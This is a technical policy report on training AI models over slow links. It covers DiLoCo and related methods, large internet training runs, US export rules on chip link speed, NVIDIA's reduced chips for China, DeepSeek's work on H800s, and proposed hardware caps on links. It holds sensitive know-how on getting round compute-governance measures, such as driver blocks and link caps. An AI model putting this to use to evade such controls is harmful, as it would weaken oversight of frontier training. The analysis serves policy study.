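In ordinary data-parallel training, the cards sum their gradients after every step, so slow links would greatly slow a large consumer cluster. But developers can have each group of cards train alone for many steps between exchanges. An internet connection can then carry the traffic, and a company has trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way. Other AI work, such as running a small model, needs almost no communication between cards.

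### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, designed it for workers with poor connections to one another. A worker can be a single card or a whole cluster. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every worker starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. It trains alone for *H* steps with an ordinary optimiser.
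3. It subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference, called the outer gradient, records the total change over the *H* steps.
4. The workers average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round starts from these.

If θ stands for the shared weights and θ*ᵢ* for those of worker *i* after *H* steps, the average over *k* workers is

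Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ (θ − θ*ᵢ*)

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of the workers' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with an outer optimiser that uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

Each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism but happens once every *H* steps, so setting *H* to 500 cuts average traffic 500-fold. In the second phase of the Puro-2B run, each server sent about 8 GB every 4.1 seconds. With *H* = 500, it would send 8 GB every 34 minutes, an average of 31 megabits a second. Home connections typically upload at about 60 megabits a second, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

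### What it costs in quality

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model of 150 million parameters with eight workers and *H* = 500. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary data-parallel training with the same amount of computing reached 15.30. Lengthening the gap between exchanges from *H* = 50 to *H* = 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9 per cent.

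DiLoCo performed no worse in the main test, but the largest model tested had only 400 million parameters. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, made a more careful comparison, tuning both methods separately for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. They used *H* = 30. The table shows how much DiLoCo changed the loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce.

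| Parameters | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of workers and shrinks as the model gets larger. In further runs with models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo did slightly better than data-parallel training, as Charles and colleagues had predicted for two workers.

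A small difference in loss can represent a large difference in computing. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one worker to eight has the same effect on loss as cutting a run's computing by a factor of 1.5.

### Compression and streaming

DiLoCo reduces average traffic but not the size of each exchange. At 60 megabits a second, the 8 GB in the Puro-2B example would take 18 minutes to send. If the cards trained for 34 minutes between exchanges and waited for each exchange to finish, they would be idle about a third of the time.

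Developers can reduce the data they exchange by sending less precise numbers or leaving most of them out. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), the report on the 72-billion-parameter run, describes a method that does both. It divides the changes to the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072 at the usual 32 bits per number, a 146-fold reduction. Each worker records what it leaves out and adds it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

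Workers can also spread the exchange over time. Streaming DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2025, divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them at different steps. Workers continue training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late. In the Puro-2B example, a steady 31 megabits a second would then be enough. According to Epoch AI, streaming combined with 4-bit numbers needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

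Streaming DiLoCo still requires the workers to keep pace with one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a method without this requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever workers are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back the updated fragments. The team simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing once a year on average. Ordinary training that could continue with fewer chips after a failure did useful work 40 per cent of the time, while training with 16 decoupled workers did useful work 86 per cent of the time.

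Google wanted reliability in very large clusters, so even companies with excellent links have their own reasons to improve these methods. Anyone with poor links can use what those companies publish.

### The largest runs over the internet

Volunteers were training models over the internet by 2021. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one such run, which took 22 days on consumer hardware. The same job would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100s, an older data-centre card. Companies have since trained much larger models over the internet, mostly on data-centre cards.

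| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Cards in use at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 112 H100s (data-centre) |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 160 B200s (data-centre) |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | about 100, a mixture of consumer, workstation and data-centre cards |

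The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo, using *H* = 100 and 8-bit numbers. The cards computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging data, so they were computing 82 per cent of the time.

Covenant AI's run was about eight times as large. It used up to 20 workers with at least eight B200s each, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication per round, so the workers spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing.

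The reported connection speeds are 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which don't fit the reported 70 seconds. After compression, each worker's update is still about 2 GB, which takes over two minutes to upload at 110 megabits a second. Downloading the updates of 19 other workers would take another ten minutes. The reported time would make sense if the speeds were in megabytes a second, which is eight times as fast. At the reported speeds, the cards would probably have been computing for a little over 60 per cent of the time, which is still enough to train the model.

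Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent but did better than Covenant-72B on some other tests. Consilience 40B was trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens but scored only 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing among the four answers, which would give 25 per cent.

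The hardware in the Covenant run matters as much as the connections. Each worker had to hold the whole model, which takes about 1,150 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. That would fill the memory of 36 RTX 5090s, or five servers, and the servers would need fast links between them or software that keeps most of the model in main memory. DiLoCo removes the need for fast links between workers but not within them. A worker with one RTX 5090 could hold only two billion parameters.

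### Splitting a model across the internet

Pluralis Research, a company that develops ways to train models over the internet, got round the memory limit by dividing the model between machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days in May and June 2026. The company split the model's 32 layers into a pipeline of seven stages, with several machines working in parallel at each stage. A contributor's card held only four layers.

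A pipeline sends activations between stages for every sequence, which would have been far too slow without compression. One sequence of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits of activations, which take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second, the minimum speed Pluralis set. But a contributor's card typically finished its calculations for a sequence in about 0.28 seconds.

The researchers therefore changed the design of the model so that each layer can add to the activations in only about 51 of 5,120 possible directions, which all layers share. A machine sends only the 51 or so coordinates for each token, and the next machine can reconstruct the activations exactly. This cut the traffic 100-fold, and the typical wait for data fell to half the computing time. The restriction also makes the model less flexible, leaving it with 8.6 billion adjustable weights, whereas a conventional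 model of the same dimensions would have about 12 billion.

Machines that hold the same layers also have to keep their weights similar. Each machine updated its own weights, and every 20 steps the machines averaged a random 5 per cent of the weights in the background. This averaging required 1/400 as much data to be sent as averaging all the weights at every step.

For each unit of peak arithmetic capacity, the system processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. A reference run on a dedicated cluster covered 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and the system's loss stayed slightly above that run's. Both runs used the same compression, so the difference reflects unreliable machines and connections, not compression. In separate tests on models with about a billion parameters, the researchers found that compression did no harm.

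Pluralis-8B is the best evidence that consumer cards can train a model of this size over the internet, but it wasn't purely a consumer run. Machines with RTX 4090s or 5090s made up 55 per cent of the 330 that contributed at some point, and only about 40 per cent of those connected in late June. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on 24 machines of its own, each rated at more than twice the speed of an RTX 5090. Together, these 24 provided 30 per cent of the system's peak computing power. The typical contributed machine had 504 GB of main memory and a 703-megabit connection, so many were probably servers, not gaming PCs.

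Developers can also split a mixture-of-experts model by putting different experts on different machines. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a two-billion-parameter model of this kind over the internet on 16 separate L40S cards.

NVIDIA's blocks on P2P and GPUDirect RDMA barely affect such runs, because the data can pass through main memory on its way to the internet. The slowest connections Pluralis accepted ran at 1/2,000 the speed of the network adapters in the Puro-2B cluster. A link cap would have to be lower than the speed of those connections to prevent this kind of training.

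### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI concludes that training frontier models over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that developers who train this way are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. The largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but at the end of 2025 they were still about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs.

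Epoch AI estimates that internet training networks could grow a further 30- to 3,000-fold, based on other projects that pool computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. In 100 days, that would amount to about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold that Anthropic recommends for regulation. This assumes that training could use all of that speed. Pluralis's system used 24 per cent of its peak, and at that rate the total would be 5 × 10^24. Bitcoin's mining network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy a data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations.

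Bandwidth may be less of an obstacle than memory. Epoch AI calculates that training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 over home connections with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years. With *H* = 500 and 4-bit numbers, communication time would fall to about 16 months, and streaming could overlap much of that with computation. But each worker would need about 10.7 TB of memory to hold the training state, as much as 336 RTX 5090s have. Developers would have to split the model across machines, as Pluralis did with a smaller model. Pipelines, like tensor parallelism, spend relatively less time on communication as models get wider, but no one in these studies has trained a model larger than 8.6 billion parameters by splitting it across machines.

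The loss of quality with many workers is a more basic problem. If every eightfold increase in workers multiplies the computing needed by 1.5, 10,000 workers would need six times as much computing as a centralised run. Epoch AI calls this estimate naive because the measurements stop at eight workers. When Douillard and colleagues went from 8 to 64 workers with a small model, total computing rose eightfold but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. Pluralis met a similar limit. The last stage of its pipeline slowed the others, but the researchers chose not to add machines there because more copies would have drifted further apart.

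Downloads can grow with the number of workers too. In the Covenant run, each worker downloaded every other worker's update. With 1,000 workers instead of 20, each would download about 2 TB per round.

DiLoCo could also help a single owner with a warehouse of consumer cards. Training the 154-billion-parameter model described earlier would involve about 840 copies spread over 67,000 cards. Each step would need about 0.45 seconds of computing, followed by 3.1 seconds of communication with GPUDirect RDMA or 7 seconds with NVIDIA's standard driver. If each copy became a DiLoCo worker with *H* = 30, communication would average 0.1 seconds per step with GPUDirect RDMA or 0.23 seconds without it. The run would also need about 3.7 times as many steps to reach the same quality, by Epoch AI's rule. It would still finish sooner than a run without DiLoCo, by about 40 per cent with GPUDirect RDMA and about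 two-thirds with the standard driver. NVIDIA's block on GPUDirect RDMA would lengthen the DiLoCo run by about a quarter, whereas it would double the length of the ordinary run. These figures are rough and leave out the traffic within each pipeline. They suggest that DiLoCo would make a link cap less effective, but that the owner would still have a much less efficient cluster.

### Work that hardly uses links

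Inference, or running a finished model, needs no link between cards if the model fits on one. To generate a token for a single user, an RTX 5090 has to read all 16 GB of an 8-billion-parameter model from its memory, which limits it to about 110 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, the card sends out less than half a kilobyte a second.

Consumer cards are unusually good value for this work because its speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth. At the prices Luo, Cui and colleagues used, an RTX 5090 provides nearly five times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as an H200.

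Larger models need several cards. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 would fill 21 RTX 5090s. In a pipeline, though, the cards pass one another only a few kilobytes for each new token, so even a severe cap would barely slow the writing of an answer. It would slow the reading of long prompts more, and the same is true of tensor parallelism.

Making synthetic data, which means using one model to write training text for another, is large-scale inference. Machines can work on different texts and send back the results whenever they finish. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project did this over the internet, splitting the model among machines in a pipeline.

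Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a trained model's reasoning, also relies heavily on inference. The model writes many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Different machines can write the answers independently, and an answer of 10,000 tokens takes up only about 40 KB. The machines need new weights as training proceeds. For a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, these total 64 GB and take 12 minutes to download on the typical connection in the Pluralis run. Meanwhile, the machines can keep writing answers with weights a few updates old.

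Prime Intellect trained a model of this size, INTELLECT-2, using answers generated by more than 800 machines. A cap could still slow the weight updates, but these can run on a small group of well-connected cards. The company later carried out a larger run, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised cluster, so it evidently preferred a cluster to training over the internet when it had the choice.

Fine-tuning an existing model also often fits on one card, like the half-hour job on an RTX 4090 described earlier. When developers do use several cards, LoRA keeps the traffic small. Instead of training a full table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it can train two tables of 4,096 by 16, which together have 1/128 as many numbers. If the same ratio held throughout an 8-billion-parameter model, the gradients would shrink from 16 GB to 125 MB per step. At 60 megabits a second, the cards could send that in 17 seconds,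 or about twice that with a full all-reduce.

Generating answers can take up most of the computing in reinforcement learning. In INTELLECT-2, the machines generating answers used four times as much computing as those updating the model. Prime Intellect had deliberately shifted work towards generation by discarding groups of answers that gave no useful training signal, so the ratio in other projects may be lower. The figure also comes from only one training run and doesn't show what share of all AI computing could continue without fast links.

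## The US export rule that limited link speed

From October 2022 to November 2023, US export rules included a link cap. Selling an AI chip to China required a licence only if the chip combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. NVIDIA responded by making versions of its best data-centre chips with slower links, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used them to train one of the strongest open models of its time. The episode shows how a manufacturer and a developer responded to a link cap, but it involved data-centre chips, whose links are many times faster than a gaming card's.

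### The 2022 threshold

The limit appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The Bureau, part of the US Department of Commerce, required a licence to export a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its total transfer rate to and from other chips was 600 GB/s or more, or a user could program it to reach that rate. The total counted both directions and every connection except those to ordinary memory.
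- Its arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations a second, came to 4,800 or more when multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

For most applicants, the Bureau would presume that it should refuse the licence. The score multiplies operations per second by the number of bits so that different number formats can be compared. For example, 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second score the same as 600 trillion 8-bit operations. NVIDIA's A100 narrowly met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 from 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 600 GB/s from its NVLink connection alone.

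Under the rule's wording about programming, the A100 would still have needed a licence if NVIDIA had slowed its links only in the driver, as it does with P2P on GeForce cards, because a modified driver could restore the speed. NVIDIA told Reuters that the A100's replacement, the A800, met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", Euronews (2022) reported.

### The A800 and H800

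NVIDIA made the A800 for China from the A100, and later the H800 from the faster H100. The table shows the versions for servers with built-in NVLink. Its totals include the PCIe connection, which also counted towards the 600 GB/s limit.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, both ways | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| PCIe, both ways | 64 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
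| Total | 664 GB/s | 464 GB/s | 1,028 GB/s | 528 GB/s |
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 312 trillion | 989 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Arithmetic score | 4,992 | 4,992 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
| Licence for China under the 2022 rule | yes | no | yes | no |

According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, the A800 differs from the A100 only in NVLink speed. The H800 differs from the H100 in NVLink speed and is also much slower at 64-bit arithmetic, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). A data sheet from the reseller Integral System lists 0.8 trillion 64-bit operations a second for the plug-in version of the H800 and 24 trillion for that of the H100. Scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the cut hardly affected training.

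The same limit cut the A100's NVLink speed by a third and the H100's by more than half, because a cap fixed in gigabytes per second removes a larger share of a faster link's speed.

ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* cites Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, who at the time saw the A800, with its slower links, as a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips. Chinese server makers were already building machines with it, and NVIDIA had about $400 million in quarterly sales at stake.

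### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 2,048 H800s, in 256 servers with eight GPUs each. Each GPU had its own 400-gigabit network adapter for training traffic, which Zhao and colleagues say compensated for the slower NVLink. The export rule limited each chip's total transfer rate, and the adapters stayed within that limit because they reach the GPU through its PCIe connection.

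DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training therefore takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama, which uses all its parameters for every token. However, this design requires more communication between GPUs. In each mixture-of-experts layer, every token goes to one shared expert and eight of 256 others, and the results have to be sent back. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), communication would have taken about as long as computing, so the GPUs would have been idle half the time if they had done one after the other.

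DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it is inefficient at the H800's NVLink speed. Instead, DeepSeek divided the layers into a 16-stage pipeline and saved memory in other ways, such as recomputing some activations rather than storing them.

The company also restricted which experts a token could use. If several of a token's experts are in the same server, the token can cross the network once and then travel to the right GPUs over NVLink. A token whose eight experts were in eight servers would need eight network transfers. DeepSeek's software chose experts from no more than four servers, which cut the maximum to four. It also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved that part of the traffic. The results came back in 16 bits to preserve accuracy.

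DeepSeek ran the remaining traffic in the background using a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which feeds small batches of text into the pipeline from both ends. Each GPU then has one batch in the forward pass and another in the backward pass, and can compute on one while it moves data for the other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the expert and pipeline traffic as fully hidden. To do this, each GPU had to hold two copies of its share of the parameters and set aside 20 of its 132 processor groups for communication.

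Much of this addresses the network between servers, which the export rule hadn't slowed. An H100 cluster with the same adapters would have had the same problem. By DeepSeek's figures, the reduced NVLink carried about 160 GB/s each way in practice, or 3.2 times the speed of a network adapter. It could therefore pass each arriving token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without causing a delay. The model sent each token to eight experts across four servers, an average of only two per server, so a full-speed NVLink would have made little difference to this traffic.

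The clearest effect of the cap was the loss of tensor parallelism. Neither paper compares H800s with H100s on the same training run, so it's hard to say how much that slowed training. The number of chips may have mattered more. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could support 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000.

### The 2023 revision

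The US government lost confidence in the link test before DeepSeek published these results. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that it had learned of chips that the 2022 controls did not cover but that had "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The description fits the A800 and H800, and Fortune (2023) presented the new rule as an attempt to stop NVIDIA from selling modified chips like these.

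The revised rule took effect on 17 November 2023. Its control text for advanced chips, which exporters have to follow, contains no test for transfer rate. Confusingly, the Bureau says in the preamble that it "retains this parameter", in reply to a public comment. A transfer-rate limit of 150 GB/s remains only in a lower category of chips. These chips need a licence mainly for export to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

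The Bureau kept the arithmetic test and renamed the score total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per operation)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. Data sheets usually count these as two operations already, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the number of bits. If a chip can work in several formats, the rule uses the highest score. It excludes advertised speeds that assume the chip can skip zeros.

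To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power, the Bureau also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. If a manufacturer cut the A100's design into three equal parts, each would have a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density as the whole chip, about 6.0, so each would still need a licence. According to Export Compliance Daily, an official said the measure targeted people who "take certain chips and string them together".

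The table shows what the 2023 rule required for exports to China.

| TPP | Performance density | Chips for data centres | Other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence | notification |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | licence | no requirement |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | notification | no requirement |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | notification | no requirement |

The Bureau still worried about chips working together, but it responded by controlling smaller chips instead of the links between them. It did not rule out a technical limit on combining chips, and it asked the public for ideas.

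### Why the rule caught the RTX 4090

The RTX 4090 was never close to the 2022 link threshold. Its only link, the PCIe slot, has about a tenth of that speed. Once the link test was gone, only its arithmetic mattered. NVIDIA rates the card at 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second without skipping zeros, so

TPP = 660.6 × 8 ≈ 5,285

This score is 10 per cent over the threshold of 4,800, and higher than the A100's. But the comparison overstates the gaming card's training performance, because the higher score comes from modes that add up results less precisely. In the usual 16-bit training format, NVIDIA limits the card to about half the A100's speed, which would give it a TPP of only 2,640. Because the rule uses the highest score, this limit didn't keep the card below the threshold.

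The Bureau treated gaming cards more leniently than data-centre chips. It exempted chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. For those at or above that limit, it created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter tells the Bureau about a planned sale to China and waits 25 days, during which the Bureau and other agencies can object. The exporter needs a written purchase order and can't use the exception for military customers. One notification covers all shipments under an order.

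This distinction depends on how a company sells a chip, regardless of how well the chip works in a cluster. Whatever its commercial purpose, NVIDIA's licence clause against data-centre use presumably helps show that GeForce cards belong in the less restricted group.

NVIDIA designed new cards for China that needed neither a licence nor a notification. It announced the RTX 4090 D in December 2023 and the RTX 5090 D in January 2025. A second version of the RTX 5090 D followed later that year.

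| Card | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | PCIe, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 64 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,708 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 64 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s | 128 GB/s |

NVIDIA switched off 11 per cent of the processing units in the RTX 4090 D and said this made games about 5 per cent slower. It kept all the graphics cores in the RTX 5090 D and slowed only the AI arithmetic, by 29 per cent. None of the three cards has a slower PCIe slot than the original.

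As with the A800, NVIDIA set the RTX 4090 D's specifications just below the limit. A customer could make up for the lost performance by buying slightly more cards, since nine RTX 4090 Ds have the same total TPP as eight RTX 4090s. The RTX 4090 D has a performance density of about 7.7, well above 5.92, so it would need a licence if NVIDIA marketed it for data centres.

### Link speed in the rules since 2023

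Without a link test, NVIDIA had no reason to keep slowing the links on its data-centre chips for China. Its next chip for that market, the H20, had only about 15 per cent of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed, which gave it a TPP of 2,368, but its NVLink ran at the full 900 GB/s. The H20 also had more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it was well suited to running trained models.

Link speed returned to the controls in April 2025 as a minor criterion. NVIDIA disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Intel reportedly told Chinese customers that the limits were 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for links and 1,700 GB/s for the two combined. The memory limit would explain why the second version of the RTX 5090 D has a memory bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s. No GeForce card comes close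 to the link limit.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. An RTX 5090 is far below both limits.

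Exporters must still state a chip's link speed in their application, and an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm it before shipment, but the January rule sets no maximum. The H200's NVLink alone is 50 per cent faster than the 2022 threshold allowed for all of a chip's connections combined. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, a US tariff introduced at the same time also uses TPP and memory bandwidth to define which advanced chips it covers.

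The January policy limits quantity more directly by capping the total TPP of a chip model's exports to China at half of what the manufacturer has shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

### From data-centre chips to gaming cards

A consumer card's links are much slower than an H800's, so DeepSeek's success in training a leading model despite the 2022 rule may not count against link caps in general. Whether DeepSeek's methods would work on consumer cards depends on how fast the links are relative to the cards' arithmetic speed. The table compares the two for servers with eight GPUs, using the 160 GB/s DeepSeek achieved over NVLink, the all-reduce speeds Luo, Cui and colleagues measured on RTX 5090s, and each card's share of the rated network speed.

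| | H800 | RTX 5090 with P2P | RTX 5090, standard driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed within a server, each way | 160 GB/s | 27 GB/s | 15 GB/s |
| Network speed per card, each way | 50 GB/s | 6 GB/s | 6 GB/s |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 210 trillion | 210 trillion |
| GB/s per trillion operations, within a server | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| GB/s per trillion operations, network | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

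An RTX 5090 with P2P has only slightly less bandwidth within a server, relative to its arithmetic speed, than the H800 had. NVIDIA's driver blocks P2P, which roughly halves that ratio. The comparison is rough because the two groups measured different kinds of traffic, but it suggests that NVIDIA's existing limits on GeForce cards are broadly similar in severity to the cap that DeepSeek worked around.

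The number of cards is a bigger difference. Matching the peak arithmetic of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 9,700 RTX 5090s in 1,200 servers. Each RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the H800, so a developer would have to spread the model's experts over more cards and servers. More of the traffic would then cross the network, which is the weakest part of a consumer cluster.

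DualPipe could not make up for a severe cap. DeepSeek's communication already took about as long as its computing, so there was little room to overlap more communication with computing. If the same system had links a tenth as fast, each step would take about ten times as long, and the developer would have to use less efficient methods, such as DiLoCo or training a smaller model on more text.

Slow links would also limit how quickly large models can run. Zhao and colleagues calculate the maximum speed at which DeepSeek-V3 could generate text for each user if each GPU held one expert and only communication took time. With a 50 GB/s adapter for each GPU, the limit is 67 tokens a second. With NVIDIA's newer system, which joins 72 GPUs by NVLink at 900 GB/s each way, it would be about 1,200. By the same formula, the 6 GB/s available to each card in the Puro-2B cluster would allow about eight.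 A pipeline would avoid most of this traffic, but adding cards to it wouldn't speed up its answers.

The 2022 rule doesn't show how much a severe cap would harm ordinary users, because few people outside data centres bought an A100 or an H100. NVIDIA could slow NVLink on the A800 without affecting anything else the chip did, but a GeForce card can connect to other cards only through its PCIe slot, which games also use.

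## What a link cap that holds would require

A government that wanted to restrict AI training would need a stricter cap than NVIDIA's driver block, one that even a determined group could not remove and that was low enough to slow training. Since 2023, researchers have designed such caps for data-centre chips, but the designs are hard to apply to gaming cards.

### The Bureau's request and RAND's fixed set

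When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its chip rules in October 2023, it asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers. It suggested it could exempt chips with such a limit from the export controls. The limit would have to prevent the training of large models "with capabilities of concern" but still allow small- or medium-scale training.

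The Bureau gave the example of a product containing up to 256 AI chips, along with their main processors and network adapters. The chips could exchange data with one another at high speed, but communication with anything outside the product could not exceed 1 GB/s "in at least one of the input or output direction". Capping one direction would be enough to slow an all-reduce, since every participant has to both send and receive. The devices would identify one another by cryptographic signatures, and each would keep its private key in a tamper-proof circuit called a root of trust. The Bureau asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent, and for comments on their cost, timeline and likely demand.

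In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, addressed the Bureau's question in a working paper. Its subtitle nearly matches the heading of that question, according to the copy of RAND's page in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. One of the paper's two proposals is the fixed set, a group of chips that communicate at high speed only with one another.

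*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a later review by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), explains the design further. The manufacturer authorises each chip in advance to connect to the others in its set. The chips check for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any. The set can still communicate slowly with the outside, so it can receive questions from users and send back answers.

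As a rough calculation, suppose several sets of 256 H100s train a 100-billion-parameter model by data parallelism, at 40 per cent of peak speed and with four million tokens per set in each step. Computing each step takes about 24 seconds. Each set then has to send about 400 GB, which takes 400 seconds at the Bureau's cap of 1 GB/s, so the step takes 18 times as long as it would if communication took no time. The cap was probably low enough to hinder the training methods most developers used in 2023, but with DiLoCo and 500 steps between exchanges, communication would add only about 3 per cent to the training time.

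Fixed sets are also inconvenient to maintain. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and O'Gara and colleagues list how to securely replace a broken chip as an open problem. They describe an alternative in which each chip enforces an adjustable cap on how many others it can communicate with. Only a regulator or another trusted body could raise the cap. The chips could encrypt everything they send, and the trusted body would control which chips get the keys. NVIDIA's H100 already has circuits that encrypt PCIe traffic, but similar protection for NVLink would probably need new circuits.

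### Slower links as a condition for export

An export exemption would give manufacturers a commercial reason to build a cap. In 2024, CNAS, a US think tank, recommended that the government use such exemptions to encourage chip security features. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) proposes a detailed version that includes fixed sets of chips and bandwidth bottlenecks.

At the time, US rules allowed each company in many countries to import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga proposed lowering this to 200 for certain countries, but keeping the higher limit for chips with a new "High Security" certificate. To qualify, a chip would need location checks, a way to greatly reduce its usefulness for prohibited activities, or both. Slowing the chip's links would be one way to meet the second requirement. Burga would not use the scheme for China or Russia,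 because a government might be able to defeat the protections.

Under the scheme's draft rule, removing the protection should take significant time or money for each chip, so that the total grows with the number of chips. This is a useful test for any cap, and NVIDIA's block on P2P fails it badly because the 2024 driver patch was free to copy once written.

The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing the 1,700-chip allowance, so Burga's amendment would now have no effect. Exempting cards with limited links could still give manufacturers an incentive under other export rules. For example, NVIDIA reduced the RTX 4090 D's arithmetic speed to meet an export threshold, and might have preferred to limit the card's links if that had earned an exemption.

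### Caps for data centres

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rates link limits built into chips as "speculative", the lowest of four readiness levels. Ansari gives limits in equipment outside the chip, such as network switches, the second-highest rating. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of how low a cap must be to prevent frontier training without obstructing other large-scale computing.

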